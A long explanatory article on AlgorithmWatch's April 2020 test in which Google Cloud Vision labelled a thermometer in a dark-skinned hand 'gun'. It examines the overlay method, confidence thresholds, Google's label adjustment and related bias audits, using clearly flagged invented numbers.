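# Google Cloud Vision and the thermometer labelled as a gun (April 2020)

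## What AlgorithmWatch tested and what the service answered

In early April 2020 Google Cloud Vision, an online service that labels the contents of pictures, returned "gun" for an image of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" for a similar image of a light-skinned person. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2020) reported these results on 7 April in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin. A second comparison used a single photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer. The service returned "gun" for the original and "tool" for a copy with a lighter colour laid over the skin. By the time the article appeared, Google had changed the service and apologised.

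"Gun" was a false positive in both comparisons, a label for something that is not in the picture. Image-labelling services like Google's routinely make mistakes, and few become news. This one did because the label seemed to depend on the colour of the hand.

### The organisation and the object

AlgorithmWatch describes itself as a non-governmental, non-profit organisation with bases in Berlin and Zurich. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat, Matthias Spielkamp and Katharina Anna Zweig founded it. It is a gGmbH, a German limited company with charitable status, and does both journalism and campaigning. *Vision, Mission & Values* lists the organisation's tasks, which include building tools to analyse automated decision-making and publicly calling out its discriminatory effects. An organisation with that purpose looks for failures and publishes the ones it finds. This is reasonable, but it means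 the public sees a striking pair of pictures and probably doesn't see any unremarkable pairs that may also have been tried.

Kayser-Bril is a French-German data journalist and self-taught programmer. AlgorithmWatch's staff profile, *Dr. Nicolas Kayser-Bril*, mentions interactive applications for *Le Monde*, a data team at the French news site OWNI, and Journalism++, which Kayser-Bril co-founded and managed from 2011 to 2017. Kayser-Bril began working for AlgorithmWatch in 2019, according to reframetech's *Nicolas Kayser-Bril*, so the thermometer story came fairly early in that work. Kayser-Bril is now its head of journalism.

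The object in the pictures is a hand-held infrared thermometer, which reads the temperature of a surface without touching it. Most people had little to do with these devices before that winter. Privacy International, a British charity that campaigns against surveillance, notes in its explainer *Infrared temperature screening* that the design suits surfaces at hundreds of degrees and that kitchens use the devices on food. During the coronavirus pandemic, staff began using them to check queues of strangers quickly for fever, one of the symptoms. The explainer shows a worker taking the temperature of a passenger arriving in Hong Kong on 7 February 2020. Some form of infrared screening was soon in use at Heathrow, Los Angeles and Kuwait airports, and Ford, Amazon and the BBC reportedly brought in thermal scanners for their own workers.

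*Temperature Checks*, a paper from the American Civil Liberties Union, calls these devices "thermometer guns". Many models have a pistol grip and a trigger, and the operator aims them like a gun, typically at the forehead, from 3 to 15 centimetres away. Software trained mostly on pictures from before the pandemic might well confuse the thermometers with guns. The shape helps explain why "gun" was a possible label, but not why the label should depend on whose hand is holding the device.

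### From a picture to a list of labels

Image-labelling software is trained on examples, without anyone writing a rule for what a gun looks like. Developers collect many pictures that people have already labelled and feed them to a program. Tarcízio Silva's *Visão computacional e racismo algorítmico* (2020) gives the example of hundreds of images labelled "dog". In the usual method, the program computes a label for each picture, measures how far that label is from the one a person gave, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the difference. After very many rounds, it can produce plausible labels for pictures that were not among the examples.

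The people who label training pictures work in a hurry. Agathe Balayn, then a doctoral candidate at Delft University of Technology, told Kayser-Bril in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* that they often earn a few cents per task. They have strong incentives to work fast and to conform to what their clients expect, and Balayn thinks this makes the training pictures less diverse and subtle. *Algorithms of Vision* (Malevé, 2021), a doctoral thesis, also stresses the speed of the work and finds an early parallel in a 2007 experiment at Caltech by Fei-Fei Li, who initiated ImageNet, one of the most popular collections of labelled pictures.

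The program learns any patterns in this material that help it match the labels, including ones that have nothing to do with the object. If the training pictures labelled "gun" showed dark-skinned hands more often than those labelled "tool", skin colour would help predict the label, and the program would tend to learn that association. Such a pattern is a spurious correlation. Kayser-Bril illustrates it with Google Translate, which translated "they are doctors" into German with a masculine noun and "they are nurses" with a feminine one, because the training texts contained more male doctors and more female nurses.

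A developer therefore can't rule out an effect of skin colour by leaving skin colour out of the design. A spokesperson for BriefCam, whose video-analysis software police forces use from Warsaw to Roubaix, told Kayser-Bril that the software could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. Kayser-Bril calls this a common misconception, and that seems right for software that works on ordinary colour pictures. Such software takes in the colour of every point in the image, so skin colour is among its inputs even if no one has defined it as a variable.

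After training, a customer can send in a new picture and get back a list of labels. Silva shows a seaside photograph for which Google's service returned sky, sea, horizon and, less literally, vacation. Each label comes with a confidence score from 0 to 1, which ranks labels by how strongly the program's calculation supports them. The score need not equal the chance that the label is right, so labels with a score of 0.6 may not be correct six times in ten. Checking this would require collecting many labels with scores near 0.6 and counting how many fit their pictures.

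The list leaves out weak labels. The service applies a threshold, a score below which it does not show a label, and this matters a good deal for reading the thermometer pictures. Here is an example with invented numbers. Let the threshold be 0.50, and let the program give a photograph these scores:

- "hand" 0.80
- "gun" 0.52
- "tool" 0.49

The customer receives "hand" and "gun". If someone then alters the photograph slightly, so that "gun" falls by 0.03 to 0.49 and "tool" rises by 0.03 to 0.52, the customer receives "hand" and "tool". The same two lists would also appear if "gun" had dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the customer can't tell from the labels alone whether the score barely crossed the threshold or fell sharply.

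### Who uses the service, and what they can see

Google sells Cloud Vision as a component for other people's software. According to Silva, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon sell similar services. All of them work through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Developers need only minimal knowledge of the field to use them, and the customers include media and technology companies with no expertise in artificial intelligence. Besides labelling objects and scenes, Google offers to identify facial expressions, logos, famous people, and violent or pornographic content.

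The customer receives only the output. Google keeps the training pictures and the model, which is the trained program with all its internal numbers, and it also chooses the vocabulary. For example, AI Business' *Google to remove gender labels from image recognition tool* reports that Google told developers by email that Cloud Vision would stop returning "man" and "woman" and return labels such as "person" instead. Customers whose products relied on the old labels had to adapt.

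Outsiders could test the service on a public Google web page, where anyone could upload a picture and see the labels. The page was a limited tool. Public Data Lab's *Memespector-GUI* (2021) describes free software that lets researchers gather results from Google, Microsoft and other services for collections of images, partly to compare and criticise the services. Testing one or two pictures on the web page takes only a photograph and an image editor. The tester can see the picture submitted and the labels returned, but not how the service produces those labels.

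### The two comparisons

The first comparison used two photographs of different people, each holding a thermometer. Kayser-Bril calls the images similar and reports that the service labelled the one with the dark-skinned person "gun" and the one with the light-skinned person "electronic device". Photographs of two people usually differ in the angle of the device, the light, the background and how much of the body is in view, and the thermometers may be different models. Any of these differences could change a label's score.

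The second comparison removed most of that variation. It used one photograph of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer, and a copy altered only by overlaying a lighter colour on the skin. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one feature, keeps the rest the same and compares the outputs. The service labelled the original photograph "gun" and the altered copy "tool".

Kayser-Bril's accounts of the test vary a little. The article on police surveillance, from later in April 2020, describes a thermometer in a hand with a light skin tone and in a dark-skinned one, which sounds like two hands, though its captions mention the overlay. A later article, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, states that it was the same hand with a light overlay. So "electronic device" belongs to the pair of photographs and "tool" to the overlay. Some accounts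 of the case give "monocular" as the harmless label, where both of these articles give "tool". The service returns a list of labels, so one picture can have several harmless ones, and different writers may have picked different ones.

In the text of these articles, Kayser-Bril reports the labels but not their scores. This makes the size of the effect hard to judge because, as the invented numbers above illustrate, "gun" may have scored just over the threshold in the original photograph or far above it.

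It is also less clear who did the work than the usual short version of the story suggests. Kayser-Bril writes that AlgorithmWatch "revealed" the result, which establishes that AlgorithmWatch published it. The caption about the overlay doesn't identify who added it, and the report of the first comparison doesn't identify who chose the two photographs. Kayser-Bril may have done all of this alone, but the published wording doesn't establish it.

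For the later article, AlgorithmWatch's staff used the overlay method again, this time to darken skin rather than lighten it. They put a dark overlay on the skin of cartoon characters and ran the images through Google's service. Kayser-Bril reports that in most cases this was enough for the service to label the character an animal instead of a human. Cartoons are very different from photographs of hands, and Kayser-Bril does not say how many characters the staff tried. Still, the result makes it somewhat less likely that the thermometer photograph was unusual in responding to an overlay at all.

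### From 3 to 7 April

The overlay result dates from Friday 3 April 2020, according to a caption in the police article. Another caption there dates the results to "before 6 April", which suggests that the output had changed by that Monday. "Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results", published on Tuesday 7 April, included a statement from Google and reported that the company had updated its algorithm. Kayser-Bril's report gives no separate date for the comparison of the two photographs.

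Google changed the service in four days, which is quick for a company of its size, but the change made the finding harder to check. Google Cloud Vision runs on Google's own computers, so a change there reaches every user. People who read the article and sent in the same pictures were testing a different system from the one that had returned "gun".

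## Did the test show racial bias?

AlgorithmWatch presented the result as racial bias. Tracy Frey, Google's director of product strategy and operations, apologized in a statement to AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril reported. She called the result "unacceptable" and acknowledged its connection with racism, but said Google's own investigation had found "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone".

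The two sides were partly answering different questions. The overlay test is fairly good evidence that skin colour changed the label on one photograph. Google's denial is about error rates, meaning whether the service calls harmless things guns more often when dark-skinned people hold them. One photograph gives very little information about those rates.

### How software could come to connect dark skin with guns

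The overlay is AlgorithmWatch's strongest evidence, because both versions show the same thermometer. Something about the recoloured skin changed the label, and Kayser-Bril attributes such results to spurious correlations in the training images.

For "gun", the obvious candidate is a correlation with violence. If dark-skinned people appeared in the training pictures more often in scenes of crime, arrest or war, dark skin would tend to raise the program's score for "gun" slightly. Usually this would do no visible harm. A photograph of a dark-skinned person eating an apple contains nothing gun-shaped, so the score would stay far below the threshold. But a thermometer with a pistol grip might already score close to the threshold, and a slight increase would then be enough to cross it.

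The Delft researcher Agathe Balayn told Kayser-Bril, for the police article of 28 April 2020, that spurious correlations can have several causes but that most of them probably stem from the training data. Her account of hurried workers, paid a few cents per task, suggests one way this could happen. A worker who has only a second or two to label a blurred object in someone's hand has to guess. If workers guess "gun" more readily when the hand is dark, the program learns those guesses as correct labels. That last step is conjecture, and in the article Balayn describes image software in general, not the thermometer picture.

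When AlgorithmWatch later asked Google about cartoon characters that the service had labelled as animals, Frey replied that even an accurate model may "learn or even amplify" biases in its data, including racial ones. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports that in 2015 Google Photos labelled pictures of the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". That earlier case makes AlgorithmWatch's explanation more plausible to start with, although Google Photos is a different product and the mistake was a different one.

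AlgorithmWatch became more cautious about the cause. In the article on the cartoons, Kayser-Bril gives three possibilities: the training pictures may include few Black people, the people who tagged them may have used racist tropes on purpose, or the engineers may not have optimised their models for fairness. Kayser-Bril concedes that no one can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

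These possibilities would lead to different mistakes, though. If the training pictures included too few dark-skinned hands, the service should make more mistakes of every kind with such hands, calling a thermometer a hair dryer or a telephone as well as a gun. If the pictures linked dark skin with violence, the extra mistakes should be mostly weapons. Testing a few hundred photographs of everyday objects might have distinguished between these explanations. The two published comparisons can't, because the service made one striking mistake in each, and both times it was "gun".

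### Google's finding

According to Frey, Google's investigation found that the service had mislabelled some objects as firearms and that "these results existed across a range of skin tones". This is a serious reply, because if the service made the same mistake with light-skinned hands, the shape of the objects was probably a major cause of the errors. The public would hear of the mistake only when the hand was dark, since nobody would write an article about it otherwise. Google was also much better placed to investigate than AlgorithmWatch, because its staff could test as many pictures as they liked, read the scores that fell below the threshold and search the training pictures.

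The finding rests on an internal investigation, and Google's statement doesn't describe the method. Google didn't say how many pictures the investigators used, which objects the pictures showed or how often the service made the mistake at each skin tone. Finding no evidence of bias in 50 pictures would mean much less than finding none in 50,000. The investigators would also have needed some way to sort the pictures by skin tone, but Google mentioned no scale in the 2020 statement. It later adopted a standard one, the Monk Skin Tone (MST) Scale, which it says it uses to evaluate the models that detect faces in images.

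Google's finding deserves some weight because the company could see things that outsiders couldn't, but not much, because nobody else can check it and Google had an obvious interest in the answer. The one specific result in the statement is also weaker than it sounds, because a service can mislabel objects at every skin tone and still do so three times as often at one end of the range as at the other.

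### What the overlay holds fixed, and what it changes

The overlay keeps the same thermometer, grip, camera angle and background, so none of these can explain the new label, but an edit meant to change one thing usually changes others.

Researchers at Google had described this problem a year earlier. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained a program to detect smiles, then used an image generator to alter faces one characteristic at a time. When an alteration shifts the program's score, they point out, the program may be responding to the characteristic itself or to some other difference between the two pictures. In their own edits, adding heavy make-up to a face often changed the hair as well, so either change could have shifted the smile score. They propose asking people to describe the differences between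 the two versions, which would at least catch the visible side effects.

A flat patch of colour on a hand has side effects. It hides or weakens the creases and shadows of real skin. It also changes the contrast between the hand and the device, making the device's outline clearer or fainter depending on its colour, and can leave an artificial edge where the patch stops. Any of these effects might have lowered the score for "gun" or raised the score for "tool".

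Not all of these count equally against AlgorithmWatch. Real dark skin also differs from light skin in brightness and in its contrast with whatever is next to it. In Google's *A closer look at the research*, a member of the company's skin-tone team says that skin tone "changes the physical properties of images". If low contrast causes the service to make errors, it will also make them in photographs of real dark-skinned people, who will be affected whether or not the software has learned anything about race. In face recognition, for example, *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that systems wrongly matched pairs of pictures more often when the skin was very dark or very bright in the image than when it was in between, and that pictures of African-Americans were darker on average than pictures of Caucasians. Better lighting can solve part of that problem, but until someone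 solves it the errors are real. The smoothed texture and the artificial edge count more against AlgorithmWatch because they exist only in the edited picture.

A few more edits would have helped to separate these explanations. The most useful would have been the reverse edit, a dark overlay on a light-skinned hand. The label "gun" should appear if colour matters, but not if the flat patch was merely disrupting whatever had looked like a gun. Another check is to cover the dark hand with a patch of its own average colour, which flattens the texture and leaves the colour about the same. If "gun" also disappears in that test, the original result had little to do with skin colour.

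There are also gentler ways to recolour skin. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) separated each picture's brightness from its hue. They found that light and dark skin differed almost entirely in brightness, so they shifted only the brightness. This preserves most creases and shadows, because neighbouring points all change by the same amount.

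The missing confidence scores are a separate problem. Denton and colleagues found that their smile detector was more sensitive to edits when a face scored between 0.3 and 0.7, near the threshold of 0.5. If the thermometer picture's score was also close to Google's threshold, a slight change in cropping or sharpness might have swapped the labels.

Colour is still the most natural explanation of the overlay result, because the edit was designed to change colour and the effect matched a familiar stereotype. Other image software also responds to skin tone. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) altered the skin in many face pictures and found that classifiers tended to rate people as more feminine and more likely to be smiling when their skin became lighter. Skin colour has no bearing on whether someone is smiling, so those classifiers were using irrelevant information.

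### From one picture to a rate

Suppose, then, that colour did change the label on this photograph. To learn whether the service makes the mistake more often against dark-skinned people, a tester needs many photographs and a way to count the results. Here is an example with invented numbers. Take 200 photographs of people holding harmless objects, and make a light-skinned and a dark-skinned version of each. The service returns these results:

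| | Light version: "gun" | Light version: no "gun" |
|---|---|---|
| **Dark version: "gun"** | 10 | 18 |
| **Dark version: no "gun"** | 6 | 166 |

Colour made no difference in 176 of the photographs, because the service returned "gun" for both versions or for neither. In the other 24, it returned "gun" only for the dark version 18 times and only for the light version 6 times. If neither colour made that label more likely, each of the 24 results would be like a coin toss, and the expected split would be 12 and 12.

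McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the actual split is from an even one. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0

A statistic at least this large would arise by chance with a probability (p) of about 0.014. An exact calculation with coin tosses gives about 0.023. Either value would be reasonable evidence of systematic bias in how the service handles such pictures. The error rate is 14% for the dark versions (28 of 200) and 8% for the light ones (16 of 200).

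Google's sentence would be true of this imaginary service, because it mislabels objects as firearms across a range of skin tones, including 16 in light-skinned hands. But it makes the mistake almost twice as often when the skin is dark.

If the split were instead 12 and 12, colour would still alter the label on 24 photographs, and a tester who found one of the 12 labelled "gun" only in the dark version would have a pair of pictures as shocking as AlgorithmWatch's. But the dark and light versions would have the same error rate. In that case, AlgorithmWatch's claim about its picture and Google's claim about its service would both be correct.

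The overlay test supplies one differing pair. A single pair has to differ in one direction or the other, so the two-sided exact p-value is 1 and the result isn't statistical evidence of a direction. Five differing pairs, all in the same direction, give a p-value of about 0.06, and six give about 0.03. That is a small number of pairs, but they may be hard to find. If only one photograph in a hundred changes its label, a tester needs about 2,400 photographs to collect 24 differing pairs. The tester also has to choose the photographs beforehand and count every one, because six pairs picked out of hundreds of attempts would prove nothing.

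Some later summaries have overstated the evidence. Mozilla's *Biased or incomplete training datasets can result in racial discrimination* says that systems at Google and Instagram "consistently" gave harmful labels to images of people with dark skin, and offers the thermometer as an example. The thermometer pictures don't show how often this happened, so they don't support the word "consistently".

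A later experiment shows that results for single pictures can look different from the totals. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used an image generator to make 200 pictures of 50 everyday scenes, with separate versions showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Ten of the scenes had a possible criminal reading, such as a person in a ski mask who could be a skier or a robber. For these scenes, the researchers asked four chatbots that accept images to choose between the innocent and criminal readings. There was no statistically significant difference between Black and white people in any chatbot's choices.

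When Fraser and Kiritchenko asked for free descriptions and stories about the same scenes, one chatbot mentioned a nonexistent gun in pictures of Black subjects from two scenes, the ski mask and a baseball bat. Either picture could have been the basis for a news story about bias against Black people. But a second chatbot described only the white man in the ski mask scene as suspicious and criminal, and his picture could have supported the opposite story. The totals also leave some doubt, because there were only ten scenes, the researchers warn that small unintended differences between the pictures may have affected the answers, and the stories associated Black men with crime in ways that the multiple-choice answers hadn't shown.

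### When colour isn't the cause of the gap

A service may make more errors on dark-skinned people for reasons other than the colour of their skin. Muthukumar and colleagues, most of whom were at IBM, found evidence of this in IBM's own service for classifying faces as male or female. They tested it on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. It was right for 98.5% of the light-skinned women and 82.5% of the dark-skinned women. They then lightened the skin of the dark-skinned women in the same photographs. Of these 212 women, the service had misclassified only 5 before the lightening and classified them correctly after it. A slower and more realistic method of recolouring raised this to 9. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin colour by itself had little effect, and suspected that differences in the lips, eyes and cheeks mattered instead.

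Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, explain how this can happen. In ordinary photographs, skin tone can be correlated with other traits. Almost no light-skinned women in the parliamentary pictures had short hair, for example, so a program that struggled with short-haired women would seem to struggle with dark-skinned ones. The researchers generated grids of artificial faces in which they could vary skin tone and hair length separately, and had people rate the results. Ordinary photographs had suggested biases by gender and skin colour, but the matched faces suggested biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair. (Muthukumar and colleagues had cropped the hair out of their pictures and found that the gap remained, so the role of hair is still in dispute.) *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023),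 which also used matched faces, in 48,000 generated pairs, still found lower accuracy for Black and East Asian groups in three research systems.

Even a large overlay test of the thermometer image would answer only part of the question. Hands have fewer distinguishing features than faces, but photographs of dark-skinned and light-skinned people holding things may still differ in lighting, clothing and setting, and the service may respond to any of these. An overlay test deliberately removes those differences. All of them together affect the people whose photographs the service mislabels, so a test of Google's denial would also have to count mistakes in unedited photographs.

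## What Google changed and what it left in place

Google publicly described the repair in only one sentence, in Tracy Frey's statement to AlgorithmWatch. Frey wrote that the company had "adjusted the confidence scores" so that the service would return more accurate labels when a photograph contains a firearm, Kayser-Bril reported. The rest of the statement is mostly an apology, in which Frey called the result unacceptable and said Google was "deeply sorry for any harm this may have caused". She apologised for the outcome but not for systemic bias in the software, which Google said it hadn't found.

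### What the adjustment could have been

Frey's sentence is consistent with at least three repairs. Google may have raised the threshold for showing the "gun" label alone, for example from 0.5 to 0.9. It may have kept the threshold and recalibrated the scores with a formula that lowers them all, for example turning 0.9 into 0.5. Or it may have retrained the model on new pictures, such as correctly labelled thermometers.

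Raising the threshold and recalibrating the scores can have the same effect on which pictures get the label. If the recalibration keeps the pictures in the same order, those that used to score above 0.9 pass in both cases. But the "gun" scores that customers saw would start at 0.9 with the higher threshold and at 0.5 with the recalibration. Retraining could also change the order, so that a thermometer scored below a revolver it had previously outscored. A customer who had saved the scores for a few dozen pictures of guns and thermometers before April 2020 could have scored them again to narrow down what Google changed, but no such comparison seems to be public.

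Frey's words, read literally, suggest recalibration, but companies may use such terms loosely in statements. Kayser-Bril later wrote that Google "now only displays" the label when the software is highly certain it sees a gun. This is consistent with a higher threshold or a recalibration, although Kayser-Bril gives no source for it and may be paraphrasing Frey. Retraining seems the least likely of the three. Four days is a short time to retrain and check a model that serves many customers, and when Google replaced the label model later that year, it gave customers a month to test the new one first.

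### What a higher threshold does

Some invented numbers show the effect. Take 1,000 photographs of dark-skinned people holding thermometers and 1,000 of light-skinned people doing the same, and count how many the service calls "gun" at each threshold:

| Threshold | Dark-skinned: "gun" | Light-skinned: "gun" | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

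The higher threshold removes 128 of the 140 errors, and 90 of those 128 affected dark-skinned people. The gap between the groups shrinks by 87%, from 60 photographs to 8, but a dark-skinned person is now five times as likely as a light-skinned one to get the label, up from two and a half times. Google and a critic could therefore truthfully report opposite changes in the disparity. The number of errors probably matters more to the people in the photographs, but the ratio is a better guide to whether the software still responds to the two groups differently.

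Other numbers can produce the same rise in the ratio. Suppose that the scores in both groups, on a suitable scale, follow the same bell curve, except that dark skin shifts the curve up by about half a standard deviation. If 100 photographs in the dark-skinned group and 40 in the light-skinned group pass the lower threshold, a threshold strict enough to leave 10 in the dark-skinned group will leave only two or three in the light-skinned group. The same shift makes a larger proportional difference at the stricter threshold because bell curves thin out faster further from the middle. Real scores may not follow bell curves, in which case the ratio could also stay level or fall.

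The higher threshold also makes the service miss more real guns. Suppose it also receives 1,000 photographs of real guns, and labels 950 of them correctly at a threshold of 0.5 but only 700 at 0.9. A customer who uses the label to find weapons in uploaded pictures now misses 300 instead of 50. If dark skin raises the score, the service will miss real guns more often when the hand holding them is light-skinned than when it is dark-skinned.

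Google has published this kind of trade-off for another feature. For a new text-reading model, Google Cloud's *Service announcements* (2021) plots the share of correct readings that score below a threshold and the share of wrong readings that reach it. Google does not appear to have published such curves for "gun", so its customers had no way to know how many real guns the service would miss because of the April change.

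Customers also couldn't undo the change. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, offers a labeller that runs on a phone and lets the developer choose the confidence threshold, which is 0.5 by default. Cloud Vision's documented label request lets customers limit the number of results but not set a threshold. They can discard weak labels themselves, but they can't recover labels that Google withholds.

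Even so, the change was a sensible first step. Google could make it quickly, without knowing why the service had confused thermometers with guns, and it would have reduced the harmful errors for everyone. It was also timely, because photographs of people pointing thermometers at each other were becoming common. If the device's shape was the main cause, as Google's finding suggested, a stricter standard for the label "gun" was a fairly direct response.

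If the software had learned to associate dark skin with guns, raising the threshold or recalibrating the scores would not remove that association. The program would still compute a higher "gun" score for the dark hand, and the few thermometers that scored above the new threshold would still get the label. The association might also affect related labels, such as "weapon", if Google had adjusted only "gun". Kayser-Bril concluded from this and other cases that Google had yet to address the root cause.

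A higher threshold also makes the association harder to detect. Suppose the label "gun" scores 0.85 for the picture with the dark hand and 0.30 for the recoloured one. At a threshold of 0.5, the overlay test exposes the difference because the label appears only for the dark hand. At 0.9, it appears for neither picture, so an outsider would see nothing wrong even though the scores haven't changed.

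### "Gorilla"

Google had already dealt with one offensive label by withholding it altogether. After Google Photos labelled Jacky Alciné and a friend "gorillas" in 2015, a spokeswoman told the BBC, in a report archived by the AI Incident Database, that the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and was taking immediate action. According to International Business Times' *Google racist blunder*, Google executive Yonatan Zunger promised that in the longer term the company would also take more care with certain words when labelling photographs of people and work on recognising dark-skinned faces better. He added that the software had previously tagged people of all races as dogs, "for similar reasons".

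Google first blocked the word "gorilla". The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018) describes how the magazine *Wired* tested Google Photos with more than 40,000 pictures of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Google confirmed that it had removed the terms because of the 2015 incident. Cloud Vision, which Google sold to businesses, still recognised gorillas, so the company could identify the animal but chose not to offer the label in its consumer app.

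The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos, but searches for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys returned nothing, although the collection included all of them. *Wired* had found baboons and orangutans in its earlier test, so Google may have widened the block since. Apple's photo app had much the same gap. A Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

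Blocking a label works like setting a threshold that no score can reach, so it removes every correct label along with every false positive. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told the Times that she had supported removing the "gorilla" label, "at least for a while". She argued that people seldom need to find a gorilla and that a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype. She also said that with billions of users, even an error that affects one person in a billion will eventually surface. Her argument is persuasive for holiday albums but weaker for guns, which a business might well have a serious reason to look for. This may be why Google kept the "gun" label and applied it less often.

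Besides blocking the word, Google worked on the cause. Two former employees told the Times that the training collection had contained too few photographs of Black people, and that Google hadn't asked enough staff to test the app before its release. Marconi said the company had since diversified its collections. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, suspected that Google and Apple might now be able to tell primates from humans, but that the companies feared for their reputations if the feature failed again. Users can't check whether he is right while Google Photos withholds the labels.

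### "Man" and "woman"

Cloud Vision switched from "man" and "woman" to "person" on 19 February 2020, seven weeks before the thermometer story. Google said in its *Vision release notes*, a public log of changes to the service, that it made the switch because nobody can infer a person's gender from their appearance. It also cited its own principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias.

The gender labels were a different kind of problem from the thermometer. Google objected to them even when they were right, so a more accurate model would not have solved the problem as Google defined it, but removing the labels did. The complaint in April was about errors in applying the label "gun", and possibly about who suffered them, rather than about the label itself. Withholding labels can reduce those errors, but it doesn't make the software any better at telling a gun from a thermometer.

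Google gave the February change its own entry in the log, with an explanation, but did not log the April change to "gun". The only April entry concerns encryption keys. A customer who relied on the log would not have known that the service had become less likely to report guns.

### "Mammals"

AlgorithmWatch's cartoon test came later, most likely in May 2021. The article doesn't state its year of publication, but Kayser-Bril refers to 2020 as past and mentions emails to Apple on 12 May and an edit on 14 May. The article also reviews seven years of workforce figures, which Google and Apple both began publishing in 2014.

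The story began when Roy A., a Berlin lawyer who campaigns against discrimination, noticed that an iPhone 8 had filed some pictures of Black people under "Tier", the German for "animal". AlgorithmWatch compared one of the pictures, which showed cartoon characters, with a slightly modified version. Apple's software labelled both versions "People", but added "Animals" only to the one with darker-skinned characters. The phone's labels were generally erratic, and a white colleague of Kayser-Bril's reported that her children had been labelled as animals too.

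Staff then sent both versions to Google's service. It returned "Mammals" only for the darker characters, while other labels, including "Human Body", were similar for both. "Mammals" is biologically correct, as Kayser-Bril concedes, but a quick search of Google Images suggested that Google applies the label only to animals.

Frey, by then a director for responsible AI, again called the result "unacceptable". She said multiple teams were investigating what had gone wrong, and that the work of fighting unfair bias "is never complete". Unlike in 2020, she conceded that models can pick up racial bias from their data and didn't announce a repair. AlgorithmWatch's article doesn't include any result from the investigation.

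Adjusting the "gun" label could not have prevented the "Mammals" label, because each label has its own score. If Google fixes offensive labels one at a time, it has to wait for someone to find the next one.

### Label detection since 2020

Google has replaced the label model at least twice since the thermometer test. According to Google Cloud's log, the company announced a new model on 16 October 2020, made it the default on 4 December and kept the old one available for another 60 days. If the cartoon test dates from May 2021, it ran on a newer model than the thermometer test, and that model still changed a label when the skin became darker. This is some evidence that an ordinary upgrade had not solved the problem, although cartoons may be a poor guide to photographs. Google announced another model in August 2024, giving customers 90 days to try it before it became the default and another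 90 days to keep using the old one. In the log, Google describes this model as improved without saying how, and doesn't mention skin tone for either upgrade.

The service still works in much the same way from the outside. According to Google Cloud's documentation, a request returns up to ten labels by default, each in English with a confidence score. For a sample picture of a street at night, the labels are "Street" at 0.87, "Snapshot" and "Town" at 0.85, "Night" at 0.80 and "Alley" at 0.71. Each label also has a "topicality" value, which measures how relevant it is to the picture as a whole. In the sample, this value is identical to the confidence score for every label. The sample may be old, because Google announced in 2024 that the new model fills in the topicality value correctly.

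Google doesn't seem to be retiring label detection. The features that Google Cloud lists as shut down in September 2025 are celebrity recognition and a version of the text reader that ran on customers' own computers. But development has apparently slowed, or at least the announcements have. As of August 2026, the newest entry in the log, from 19 December 2024, concerned the filter for explicit content.

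Google announces new models, but the "gun" adjustment shows that it can change an individual label without an entry in the log, so customers can't rely on the log to explain why results changed. In *Model changes*, a thread on a Google developer forum, a user complained that the service no longer found objects it had found in about June 2021, and asked how Google communicates such changes. The reply was that the release notes showed no change to the default model, but Google might have altered the output without replacing the model.

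No one appears to have published a repeat of the thermometer test, although researchers have compared the labels the service gave other pictures in 2018 and 2021. A repeat would take little effort and could usefully record the scores for related labels such as "weapon" as well as "gun". But it could test only the current model, because access to the one Google used in April 2020 ended in early February 2021.

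## What larger tests and later gun-detection errors add

Researchers have tested Google's service and its competitors on far more pictures than AlgorithmWatch used, enough to measure how often a person's apparent race changes a label. These tests are only indirect evidence about Google's denial, because they compare faces, whereas AlgorithmWatch recoloured a hand.

### Tests of labelling services

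A month after the thermometer story, Joo and Kärkkäinen described a counterfactual test of the services sold by Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai in *Gender Slopes* (2020). They collected web photographs of people in 129 occupations and used software to change the apparent race of one face in each photograph. The software kept age and expression constant, and the researchers applied its changes only to the skin of the face, so the hair, clothes and background stayed the same.

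Each photograph yielded five versions, from −2 (the most Black in appearance) to 2 (the most white). For each label, the researchers counted the photographs that received it at each setting, divided the five counts by the middle one and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is their measure of sensitivity. It is positive if the label becomes more common as the faces become whiter, negative if it becomes less common, and zero if race makes no difference. Here are invented counts for one label:

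| Setting | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with the label | 88 | 94 | 100 | 106 | 112 |
| Divided by the middle count | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

The bottom row rises by 0.06 at each step, so the slope is 0.06. The label is 27% more common at the white end than at the Black end.

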